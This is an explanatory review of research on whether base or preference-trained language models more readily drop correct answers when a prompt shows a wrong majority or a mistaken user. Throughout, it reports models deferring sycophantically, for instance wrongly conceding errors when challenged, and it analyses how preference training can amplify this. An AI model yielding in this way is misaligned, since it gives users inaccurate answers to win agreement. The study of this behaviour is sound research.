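# Do base or preference-trained language models yield more to a wrong majority?

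## The question, the Asch experiment and the stages of training

A large language model, the kind of text-predicting system behind chat assistants, can abandon a correct answer when other speakers contradict it. Suppose an experimenter asks a model which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon. The model answers B. When the experimenter puts the same question in a fresh prompt and adds six lines in which Participants 1 through 6 each choose A without giving a reason, the model answers A.

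Six speakers who agree on an incorrect option form a wrong majority. Researchers disagree about which part of a language model's training makes it give way to one. Developers train a model in stages, and the first produces a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of ordinary text. Later stages turn it into an assistant. One of them, preference training, uses judgements of which of two responses is better. If base models already follow wrong majorities, the tendency comes from learning to predict text. If only preference-trained models do, developers have taught it to them, presumably without meaning to.

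### Asch's line experiment

The test comes from social psychology. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes an experiment with 123 male college students, each of whom joined a small group for what he thought was a study of eyesight. The experimenter showed the group one card with a vertical line and another with three, and each person said aloud which of the three matched the first. The task was easy because the two wrong lines were off by between three quarters of an inch and an inch and three quarters. Everyone in the group except the student was a confederate whom Asch had told beforehand what to answer. On 12 of the 18 trials, the critical trials, the confederates all chose the same wrong line.

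People who match such lines alone err less than 1% of the time, but Asch's subjects went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their answers on the critical trials. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded, and some yielded nearly every time. In interviews afterwards, some of those who yielded most said they had quickly concluded that the group was right, while others said they had gone along to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results.

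Asch also varied the number of opponents. Subjects erred in 3.6% of answers against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. Adding more opponents hardly changed the rate, which was 31.2% with fifteen. Having support mattered more than the size of the majority. When one other person gave the correct answers, subjects erred a quarter as often as they did against a unanimous group. Even a dissenter who chose a line further off than the majority's reduced errors to 9%.

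Later experiments have replicated Asch's finding. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 students in Bern, using five confederates per group and six critical trials out of ten. Their subjects erred on 33% of the critical trials, with rates from 10% to 47% depending on the item. A second group, which earned one Swiss franc for each correct answer, still erred 25% of the time. Franzen and Mader also cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith, who found an average of 25% over 44 strict replications. "About a third" is therefore a fair summary of Asch's own result but somewhat high for people in general.

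### Two reasons to follow a group

Deutsch and Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, published the same year as Asch's article, distinguished two kinds of influence that could have affected the people in his experiment. Informational influence is the pull to accept what another person says as evidence about reality. Normative influence is the pull to meet another person's expectations, for instance to avoid ridicule. Someone under purely normative influence can give the group's answer without believing it.

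To separate normative from informational influence, Deutsch and Gerard changed the setting and kept the majority's answers the same. Students who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.08 errors in the majority's direction over two series of 18 judgements. Students behind partitions, who pressed buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel, averaged 5.92. When the experimenters told students in the same partitioned set-up that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets, the average rose to 12.47. The lights carried the same information in both partitioned conditions, so Deutsch and Gerard attributed the difference to normative influence. Privacy did not eliminate the majority's influence, although they noted that many students had not realised their answers were anonymous.

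This scheme applies only partly to language models. Informational influence carries over, since six matching answers are some evidence that the answer is right, and an unsure reader should give them some weight. Normative influence is harder to apply, because a model answering a single prompt faces no social disapproval. It might still behave as if it did, if its training favoured responses that people found agreeable. Writing the letter A six times may also make a seventh A more likely regardless of who the speakers are supposed to be, an effect that hardly arises with human subjects.

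### The experiment as text

To run the Asch experiment on a model, researchers put the other participants' answers in the prompt. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024), which also compared base models with their assistant versions, puts the model in the place of Asch's subject, and its basic prompt gives no information about the confederates except their choices. This was a response to an old criticism that Asch had not controlled eye contact and other cues between confederates and subject. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) uses a typical layout, in which seven numbered participants each give the same wrong letter and the model is then told to reply with only a letter. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, described the other speakers as four AI assistants and gave each a short sentence such as "I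 believe it is A."

Asch could assume that his subjects saw the right answer. An experimenter testing a language model has to check whether it knows the answer, and so asks each question twice, once alone and once with the majority's wrong answer. The model's known items are the questions it answers correctly when asked alone. The yielding rate, which many papers call the conformity rate, is the share of known items on which the model switches to the majority's wrong answer.

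Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly on its own. When shown a wrong majority, it keeps 56 of those 80 answers, changes 20 to the majority's option and changes 4 to another wrong option. Its yielding rate is 20 out of 80, or 25%. The rate excludes the 20 questions the model first got wrong. The 4 other changes don't count as yielding because they show that the prompt affected the model's answers, but not that the model followed the majority.

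Some items are counted as known only because the model guessed correctly, since picking at random among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time. Hussain and Nielbo estimated that guesses made up roughly 12% of the correct answers on an easier test and as much as 57% on a hard one. This affects comparisons between stages of training. A checkpoint (the saved weights of a model at the end of one stage) with less knowledge will have more guesses among the items counted as known, and may look more pliable for that reason alone.

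### What each stage of training rewards

Pretraining produces the base model. The developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its weights to lower the sum of −log p(token | preceding text), so that it assigns a higher probability to each token that actually comes next. This training makes true statements more probable only so far as they are common in the text. Given a transcript in which six people have answered "oxygen", a base model continues the document without any instruction to be right, and in many documents a seventh person would agree.

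Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. People or other models write example prompts with good responses, and the developer trains the model to reproduce the responses, still using next-token prediction. Because the model learns to imitate the examples, the effect of SFT on yielding should depend on what they contain, for instance whether the assistant in them ever contradicts anyone.

In preference training, the model writes two responses to a prompt, and a human rater, or a model standing in for one, marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first trains a reward model, a separate network that gives each response a score r. The developer fits the scores so that the probability that raters prefer response A to response B is 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance that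 raters prefer it. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty that keeps the model close to its SFT checkpoint.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but doesn't use a reward model. For both the preferred and the rejected response, the developer takes the log-probability under the model being trained and subtracts the log-probability under a frozen copy of the starting checkpoint. Training then increases the result for the preferred response relative to the result for the rejected one. RLHF and DPO both train the model towards responses that raters favour, so if raters tend to prefer responses that agree with them, the model also learns to agree.

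Many developers add reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, sometimes after preference training and sometimes in place of part of it. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check without a rater's opinion, such as sums with a known result or code that must pass tests, and earns a reward only when its answer passes. Agreeing with a wrong answer therefore gains the model nothing, but it gets practice resisting other speakers only if the problems include them.

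An instruct model is the released assistant version of a base model, trained with SFT and usually also with preference training. It is the version most people use and most researchers test.

### How far released models yield in 2026

Hussain and Nielbo ran the largest of these recent tests, on 23 open-weight (publicly downloadable) instruct models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. They used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects; GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science; and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without answer options. The average yielding rates, in per cent, were as follows.

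| What the other assistants said | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong answers, one correct | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong answers, stated plainly | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong answers, stated with certainty | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong answers, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

Models thus changed more than a fifth of their correct MMLU answers after four plain assertions, and nearly three quarters of their correct SimpleQA answers after four assertions with a thin reason attached. Under the plain majority, 84% to 89% of the changed answers matched the one the other assistants had named, which is hard to explain if the longer prompt had merely confused the models. Still, Hussain and Nielbo used a single wording for each condition and had no control prompt with irrelevant text of the same length.

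Guessing explains part of the rates. When Hussain and Nielbo kept only the answers that a model had held against one wrong peer, four peers reversed 14.7% of them on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA. These figures are probably too low, because the filter removes both guesses and known answers that one wrong peer was enough to change.

Accuracy predicted yielding better than model size did. Across the 23 models, the yielding rate on MMLU fell as accuracy rose (correlation −0.64) but was unrelated to the number of active parameters (+0.01). Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the correlation between yielding and accuracy was −0.92. Models yield most where they are least able to check an answer themselves, which looks more like informational influence than sycophancy.

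The models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* are only loosely comparable with Asch's subjects, although the paper sets its results against his 1951 figure of about 32%. Asch's lines were so easy that his subjects knew the answer on nearly every trial, whereas most of these models get most GPQA questions wrong. One correct voice among the four helped the models, as it helped people, although it also reduced the number of wrong voices from four to three. A dissenter who gave a different wrong answer helped Asch's subjects a great deal but barely helped the models, which kept their correct MMLU answers 1.5 points more often, within the margin of error.

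The most capable models also shift, though this was measured differently. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The models filled the blank in ten English sentences, one of them about a plain-looking soup that turned out to be surprisingly "____". Each model first filled each blank 100 times in its own words, and any word it wrote in at least 5% of those trials counted as one of its preferred words. Another model then supplied words that would fit the blank but that the tested model had never written, at near, medium and far distances in meaning from its favourite.

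The test itself was multiple choice. Each question offered four words, two under study and two fillers, and the model first answered it 100 times alone. It then answered another 100 times after one, two, five or ten other participants had all named the same word. This was always the word under study that the model had chosen less often alone. The result is the change, in percentage points, in how often the model picked that word. With ten participants, the shift averaged 49 points when the word was another of the model's preferred words, 30 points for a near word, 24 for a medium one and 0 for a far one. The shift hardly changed between five and ten participants, much as conformity in Asch's experiment had levelled off after three.

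These shifts are not rates of yielding, because "tasty" is not an error where "delicious" is the favourite. The experiment therefore has no known items and, strictly speaking, no wrong majority. It shows that agreement among other speakers can determine which word a frontier model chooses from those it already treats as plausible. The far words come closest to Asch's plainly wrong lines, and no model shifted by more than 2 points on them.

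Neither set of figures can show the effect of training, because all 23 of Hussain and Nielbo's models had been instruction-tuned, the six frontier models were also finished products, and none was compared with a base checkpoint. The rates for finished models range from 1.8% on MMLU for Yi-1.5-34B-Chat to 83.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, but those two models differ in pretraining text, architecture and fine-tuning data. To attribute the tendency to a training stage, a researcher has to test checkpoints of one model from before and after that stage on the same known items.

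Few people have compared the stages of training using a wrong majority. Much of the stage-by-stage evidence concerns sycophancy, which is deference to the user's stated view or objection. A model could defer to the user but not to a majority, or the reverse, so these results are only indirect evidence about majorities.

There are three views of the evidence. One is that preference training teaches deference, because raters reward agreement and the model extends the habit to other speakers. Another is that base models yield more, because they continue whatever pattern the prompt sets up, and that tuning reduces this tendency. The third is that deference comes from pretraining or SFT, before preference training begins, and that preference training only strengthens or weakens it.

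## The view that preference training teaches deference

If preference training teaches models to agree with users, it could also lead them to agree with anyone else whose answer appears in the prompt. A model would then follow a wrong majority for much the same reason that it follows a mistaken user. Researchers have studied deference to users in some detail, but they have mostly assumed that it extends to peers.

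### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the original case for this view in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that all five deferred to users. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure. When a user questioned its correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake 98% of the time. All five had been trained on human feedback, but that alone doesn't show that the feedback caused the deference, so Sharma and colleagues examined the feedback itself.

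Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset in which people had marked the more helpful response. They used GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature and converts the total into the probability that people prefer one response to the other. It correctly predicted 71.3% of the judgements held back from the fitting, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

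Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of raters' preferences, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. The effect was modest, as no single feature changed the probability of preference by more than about 6 percentage points (from 50% to 56%, for example). Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal, and agreement conflicts with truth only when the user is wrong.

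Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 common misconceptions. They compared a persuasive response that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. The reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeable response above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction highest, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable response higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access mostly preferred explained corrections to agreeable responses, though less reliably on harder misconceptions.

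The 95% figure probably overstates the reward for agreement. The bare corrections gave no details, while each agreeable response was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, and in it the reward model preferred the agreeable response mainly on claims that are hard to check.

A reward model that sometimes favours agreement does not necessarily make a trained model more agreeable overall. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds of sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Feedback sycophancy (kinder criticism of a text the user likes) and mimicry sycophancy (repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem) increased. They reported no such increase in answer sycophancy (the shift in accuracy when a user suggests an answer). In a second training run, with a different model and reward model, feedback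 and answer sycophancy increased and mimicry sycophancy showed no clear trend.

Sharma and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest reward. Selecting with Claude 2's reward model reduced both answer and mimicry sycophancy. Answer sycophancy, the closest of the three types to the majority experiments, thus rose in one setting and fell in another. The models were also already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so Sharma and colleagues thought pretraining and SFT probably contribute. They added that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have trained it out, and Claude 2's did not.

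### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically when preference training increases agreement and when it reduces it. Let x be a prompt in which the user makes a false claim, y a response and r(x, y) the reward. The reference model, π_ref, is the checkpoint from which preference training starts, normally the SFT checkpoint. (Shapira and colleagues call it the base policy, but it is not a base model in the sense used here.) Training looks for the model π that maximises

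average reward under π − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from the reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving. A smaller β allows training to change the model more. The best possible solution has an exact form:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Training thus multiplies the probability of each response the reference model might write by a weight, exp(r/β), that grows with its reward. It follows that

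change in the probability of agreeing = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

where A is 1 if a response agrees with the false claim and 0 if it corrects it, and the covariance is over responses from the reference model. In words, agreement increases exactly when agreeing responses have a higher average weight than corrections.

Suppose the reference model agrees with a wrong claim with probability 0.3, every agreeing response earns 0.5 more reward than every correction, and the penalty β is 0.25. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this penalty, so their β would be 4.) The extra reward multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, to about 3.17, which is a probability of about 0.76.

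If corrections earn 0.5 more instead, the same calculation divides the odds by 7.4, and the probability of agreeing falls from 0.3 to about 0.05. Preference training can therefore reduce deference as strongly as it can increase it. The result also depends on the starting point:

| Probability of agreeing before training | After, if agreement earns 0.5 more | After, if correction earns 0.5 more |
|---|---|---|
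| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.001 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.55 |

If a reference model almost always corrects the user, preference training changes its behaviour little in absolute terms, even when the reward favours agreement. If the same holds for majorities, preference training should increase yielding most on questions where the SFT checkpoint is already uncertain. That would fit Hussain and Nielbo's finding that models yield most in the subjects where their knowledge is weakest, although ordinary uncertainty would explain it just as well.

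### Where the bias comes from

The reward gap must come from the preference data. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correction show directly whether raters prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues proved that if the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, the average reward gap equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response in these comparisons.

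A gap of 0.5 means that raters choose agreement about 62% of the time. In the worked example, this fairly mild preference raised the model's rate of agreement from 30% to 76%. If raters chose agreement only 56% of the time, matching the largest effect Sharma and colleagues found for any feature, the rate would still rise to about 53%. These figures depend on the assumed β, but they show how training can turn a small bias in the ratings into a large change in behaviour.

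The share of comparisons that agreement wins does not always predict how preference training will change the rate of agreement. Suppose raters prefer 90% of agreeing responses to corrections 60% of the time, but the other 10% are so plainly false that raters prefer them only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, yet its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Very light training would reduce agreement a little. Training with β at 0.25 would instead raise it from 30% to about 66%, because the model would mostly stop writing the plainly false responses and keep the persuasive ones.

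Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may like a response that feels supportive even if they don't share the user's belief, or they may hold the same mistaken belief and mark the correction as wrong. The paper conjectures that, if shared mistakes matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, but it does not test this.

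They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that agrees with a false claim. The penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the average weight of agreeing responses to that of corrections, or zero if corrections already have the higher weight. In the worked example, the penalty is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and leaves the probability of agreeing at 0.3. Among all models that agree no more often than the reference model, the model trained with this penalty stays closest to the result of ordinary preference training.

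The penalty only prevents deference from increasing, so a model that was already too deferential after SFT remains so. Using it also requires a developer to detect agreement reliably and know which claims are false. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with the penalty.

They tested whether reward gaps occur in practice, using prompts in which a user suggested a wrong answer or objected to the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing responses and 64 corrections and scored them with three public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. In best-of-N sampling from an SFT model, increasing N led to more agreement on those prompts and less on the others, as the theory predicts.

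The same SFT model became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning. This is direct evidence for an increase at the preference stage, but it comes from one pair of checkpoints and concerns deference to a user. The increase is also larger than a count of prompts would suggest, since corrections earned more reward than agreement on most prompts, but a minority with large reward gaps could have outweighed the rest. The measured gaps may also partly reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions to produce the agreeing responses and the corrections.

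### From the user to peers

The mathematics also applies when the false claim comes from someone other than the user, so A could stand for agreement with six wrong participants. But the preference data would then have to contain pairs in which one response follows a mistaken group and the other doesn't. The conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed were between one person and one assistant. Training on such data can affect how a model treats a majority only if the model generalises from the user to other speakers.

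Several papers treat this generalisation as settled. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), which studies groups of models that debate a question, attributes their readiness to agree largely to RLHF, which it says penalises confrontational or dissenting responses. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls conformity "scaled sycophancy", in which the group amplifies the same social signal that a single user sends. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) are more careful in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, a study of trust in experts, friends and other models. They call it plausible that training rewards deference to whatever the prompt contains and that models extend this to groups, but they also describe conformity to a group as distinct from sycophancy. They tested only instruction-tuned models, so they could not check where the behaviour came from.

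*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) comes closer to testing whether sycophancy learned from users explains why debating models abandon correct answers. The researchers told the models that they would earn a score for being correct and should maximise it. If the models had been favouring agreement over accuracy in a way that instructions could override, they should have changed fewer correct answers to incorrect ones, but the number of such changes did not appear to fall. However, a habit trained into the weights might not respond to such an instruction, so the result doesn't rule out RLHF as the cause.

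Most tests put the peers' answers in the user's message, which makes the question harder to settle. Bajaj and Tiganj's prompt, for example, includes "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO." A model that has learned to agree with users could take this as a hint about what the user believes, and its answer would look like conformity to the nine experts.

Kumarappan and Mujoo (*Not Just RLHF*, 2026) separated these possibilities by moving the same text to different parts of the conversation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly with a probability above 0.8 when asked alone. For each question, three other models had written arguments for the same wrong answer. The researchers placed these arguments in the user's message, in earlier assistant turns (where the model's own replies normally appear) or in the result of a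 simulated tool call. In other conditions, the user simply insisted on the wrong answer, or the message presented the arguments as unnamed "perspectives". The researchers measured how often the model yielded in each condition.

| How the wrong answer appeared | Yielding rate (%) |
|---|---|
| User insists on it | 44.0 |
| User insists on it, at the length of the peers' arguments | 45.5 |
| Three unnamed perspectives in the user's message | 35.75 |
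| The same, with a closing line stating that all three agree | 81.0 |
| Three named models and the closing line, in the user's message | 75.75 |
| The same arguments in assistant turns | 97.75 |
| The same arguments in a tool result | 98.0 |

The model yielded more when the arguments were no longer in the user's message, although it should have yielded less if it had been yielding only to please the user. The user's own insistence also had much less effect than a message reporting that three models agreed. Both results are hard to reconcile with the idea that conformity is just sycophancy towards the user.

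The results don't show a separate response to peers either. In assistant turns, the wrong arguments look like the model's own earlier statements, so a model might stick to them for consistency. A tool result usually contains information the model is supposed to use. In the user's message, most of the effect came from the sentence saying that everyone agreed, which could count as evidence from the group or as an assertion by the user. The test also covered only one small model, and the prompt forced it to complete the words "The correct answer is (".

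Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on multiple-choice questions that each model answered correctly alone. They attributed the same wrong answer to the user, to a neutral third party or to a source that seemed credible, such as an expert, a reference work or several independent sources that agreed. The models followed the user more often than the neutral third party, and credible sources far more often than the user. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, a model that changed its answer sided more often with the source.

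The models deferred more to the user than to a neutral third party, as they would if preference training taught deference to users in particular. But credible sources had a stronger effect, which suggests that deference to users is a small part of a more general readiness to accept claims in the prompt. The researchers also told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. This made little difference to how far a user's false belief changed the answer. If the models were agreeing to win the user's approval, they should have agreed less when only the grader would see the answer. Still, reinforcement learning could produce a habit of agreeing that doesn't depend on who will see the answer.

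Deference to users and deference to credible sources seem to be linked. On a mix of questions that the models had first answered correctly and questions they had first answered incorrectly, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time. Instructions that warned only against agreeing with the user also made the models less willing to follow credible sources. When Shapira, Cheng and Orgad set to zero a small number of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, the models also responded less to corrections from reliable sources.

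This is the best available support for extending the argument from users to peers, since it suggests that training that makes a model defer more to users could make it defer more to others as well. But a general tendency to accept what the prompt contains could instead have come from pretraining, then appeared as sycophancy once a user was present. Every frontier model in the study was a finished product, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

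### What should happen at the preference stage

If preference training is the main source of deference to majorities, yielding on the same known items should increase most between the SFT checkpoint and the preference-trained one. The increase should be larger when the preference data favour agreement, and should disappear or reverse when they favour correction. It should also remain when the majority's answers appear outside the user's message. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards should not produce this increase.

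Comparing a base model with its instruct version is a weaker test than measuring yielding at successive checkpoints, because it can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) from that of preference training. SFT could reduce yielding before preference training increases it again. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that base models yielded at least as often as their instruct versions in 10 of 12 cases. This is evidence against preference training as the sole cause of yielding, but yielding could still have increased during that stage.

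## The view that base models yield more and tuning steadies them

The opposite view is that base models follow a wrong majority more readily than assistants do, and that tuning makes them steadier. The best evidence comes from *Conformity in Large Language Models*, which Xiaochen Zhu, Caiqi Zhang and colleagues at Cambridge and Sheffield released in 2024 and published in 2025. They tested base and instruct versions of the same models against a majority, whereas most evidence about preference training concerns a single mistaken user.

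### Four pairs of models

Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models: Meta's Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Alibaba's Qwen2-7B and Google's Gemma-2-9B. They placed each model's known items in the transcript of an imaginary experiment. The model is told that it is one of K participants and should answer from its own knowledge. An organiser asks the question, Participants 1 to K−1 all give the same wrong answer, and the last line identifies the model as Participant K, whose turn it is to answer. K ranged from 2 to 10, so the model faced one to nine confederates.

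The researchers picked the wrong answer at random, separately for each size of majority. They used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, so repeating a prompt would have produced the same answer. For each size of majority, they counted the answers that stayed correct, those that switched to the majority's choice (which gives the yielding rate) and those that changed to something else.

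A long transcript might distract a model even if the participants disagreed with each other. As a control, Zhu and colleagues gave each confederate a randomly chosen wrong answer, so that the group had no common position. Adding more of these confederates made little difference to the accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whereas adding unanimous ones reduced it considerably, so the drop came mainly from the agreement rather than the length of the transcript. The published comparison doesn't include a base model, which might have more trouble with a long transcript.

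On MMLU, the instruct version yielded less than the base version in all four pairs. The reduction was clear for Gemma-2 and Llama-3 but slight for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base versions already yielded little. The paper plots the rates and describes the differences only in words. The general claim that base models yield more therefore depends mostly on Gemma-2 and Llama-3. Mistral and Qwen2 show that a model can already be fairly resistant to a wrong majority after pretraining.

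Zhu and colleagues also compared the two versions of Llama-3-8B on sycophancy, using TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options. In their example, a user asks for the Latin term meaning "word for word" and says they trust the answer must be "Literalis". On questions the model had previously answered correctly, the base version adopted the user's wrong answer 63.20% of the time and the instruct version 25.18% of the time. If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, the instruct version should have had the higher rate.

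The base version's sycophancy rate of 63.20% may be too high. For both versions, the percentages of sycophantic and correct answers add up to exactly 100, which is surprising for open-ended questions that a model can get wrong in many ways. If the researchers counted every incorrect answer as sycophantic, the base version's rate would include ordinary mistakes and off-topic replies. A base model is more likely to produce these because it hasn't been trained to answer users.

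### Confidence, tone and dissent

A model gives up some answers much more readily than others. Zhu and colleagues divided the MMLU questions each instruct model knew into those on which it never yielded, whatever the size of the majority, and those on which it yielded at least once. When asked alone, all four models had been more confident about the first group, as measured by the probability they gave their chosen option (p < 0.001 for each model).

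The same pattern appeared on PopQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, where the researchers estimated confidence from how consistently a model answered. Llama-3-8B-Instruct yielded to at least one size of majority on every PopQA question, so they had to relax their definition of a resistant item. Across the 57 MMLU subjects, the model yielded less often where it was more accurate, with a correlation of −0.78. Hussain and Nielbo later found a similar relationship across 23 models.

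Confidence might also explain the difference between base and instruct versions. *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) attributes the benefit of instruction tuning to greater confidence in the truth, so an instruct model could yield less often without being harder to influence.

The confederates' tone also affected the results. Models yielded more when the confederates spoke conversationally ("I think it is Kings", "My answer is Kings") or confidently ("Kings, of course") than in the basic condition, where the confederates only named an answer. Hesitant phrasing reduced yielding in Gemma-2 and Llama-3 but increased it in Mistral and Qwen2. In Hussain and Nielbo's tests, however, a majority that claimed certainty was less persuasive than one that stated its answer plainly, so the effect of confidence may depend on the wording or the models.

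Zhu and colleagues tried two ways of making the models more resistant. The first, Devil's Advocate, adds a confederate who gives a different wrong answer. This greatly reduced yielding in Gemma-2 and Llama-3, but helped Mistral and Qwen2 less, as they had less room to improve. The benefit doesn't seem to be general, because a similar dissenter barely helped the models in *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

Dissent also reduced sycophancy on TriviaQA. When the user suggested two wrong answers, as in "Literalis or Fidelis", the rate fell from 63.20% to 41.37% for the base version of Llama-3-8B and from 25.18% to 12.37% for the instruct version. But a user who names two possible answers is unsure which is right, so the weaker claim, rather than the dissent, may explain the drop.

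Zhu and colleagues developed the second method after examining attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Llama-3-8B-Instruct attended heavily to the repeated answer letters and much less to the number of participants, so they replaced the list of answers with one sentence in which the organiser said that all the previous participants had chosen B. This change reduced yielding substantially.

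The summary gives the model the same information about the group as the list does. A model that treated the participants as witnesses should have yielded about equally to both, so the repeated letters probably had an effect of their own. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tests this possibility by removing the speakers. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that a sentence announcing agreement made their model yield far more, but they added the sentence to three full arguments, while Zhu and colleagues used it in place of the individual answers.

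### Why a base model might copy the majority

A base model predicts how a document will continue, and a run of identical answers is evidence about what kind of document it is. Suppose everyone repeats the first speaker in 10% of transcripts, and people answer independently in the other 90%. Suppose also that a speaker who isn't repeating someone else has a 10% chance of choosing a particular wrong option. If every speaker so far has chosen that option, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the next one will too.

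| Identical wrong answers so far | Probability that everyone is repeating the first speaker | Probability that the next speaker gives the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 10% | 19% |
| 2 | 53% | 57% |
| 3 | 92% | 93% |

The starting figures are invented, but they show that an ideal text predictor could give the majority's answer even with full information about the correct one. After fine-tuning, the model instead writes an assistant's reply. If the assistant in the training examples is usually right, a run of wrong answers becomes a worse predictor of the next answer.

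A base model could also copy the majority without estimating what kind of document it is reading. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, parts of a model's attention mechanism that find an earlier passage resembling the current one and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. If every participant in a list has answered "B", such a head would make "B" more likely as the next answer.

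Earlier experiments with flipped labels suggest that tuning can weaken the influence of patterns that contradict what a model has already learned. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models solved examples in which every label was wrong, such as positive film reviews marked "negative", then asked them to label a new item. The researchers scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would remain accurate, while one that followed them would fall below the 50% expected from guessing.

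With all labels flipped, accuracy fell as low as 31% among Google's PaLM base models. Flan-PaLM, the same models after further supervised training on tasks written as instructions, did no worse than guessing. In this case, tuning made the models less likely to follow a misleading pattern, even without preference training.

Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar", which the models could learn only from the examples. Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B on this test by 9.6 percentage points, so tuning had not made the models worse at following patterns in general. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning strengthens both the ability to learn from examples and the use of prior knowledge, but the second more. If the same applies to majorities, tuning should help most on questions where the model has firm prior knowledge, and little where it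 has none.

But some tuned models follow flipped labels very closely. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Wei and colleagues did not compare OpenAI's tuned models with GPT-3, because they couldn't tell whether instruction tuning was the only difference.

The tuning data also affects whether fine-tuning makes a model more or less likely to follow a pattern that conflicts with its knowledge. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further training on tasks whose usual labels have been replaced with arbitrary symbols, so the model has to rely on the examples in the prompt. This training restored much of the ability to follow flipped labels that models had lost in instruction tuning, even though it included no flipped labels.

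Flipped labels differ somewhat from a wrong majority because they can reasonably be read as a new definition of the task. Wei and colleagues usually gave 16 examples of each class, and a model that follows them may be doing what the user wants. Six participants who say that the atmosphere is mostly oxygen are making a false claim without changing what the question means.

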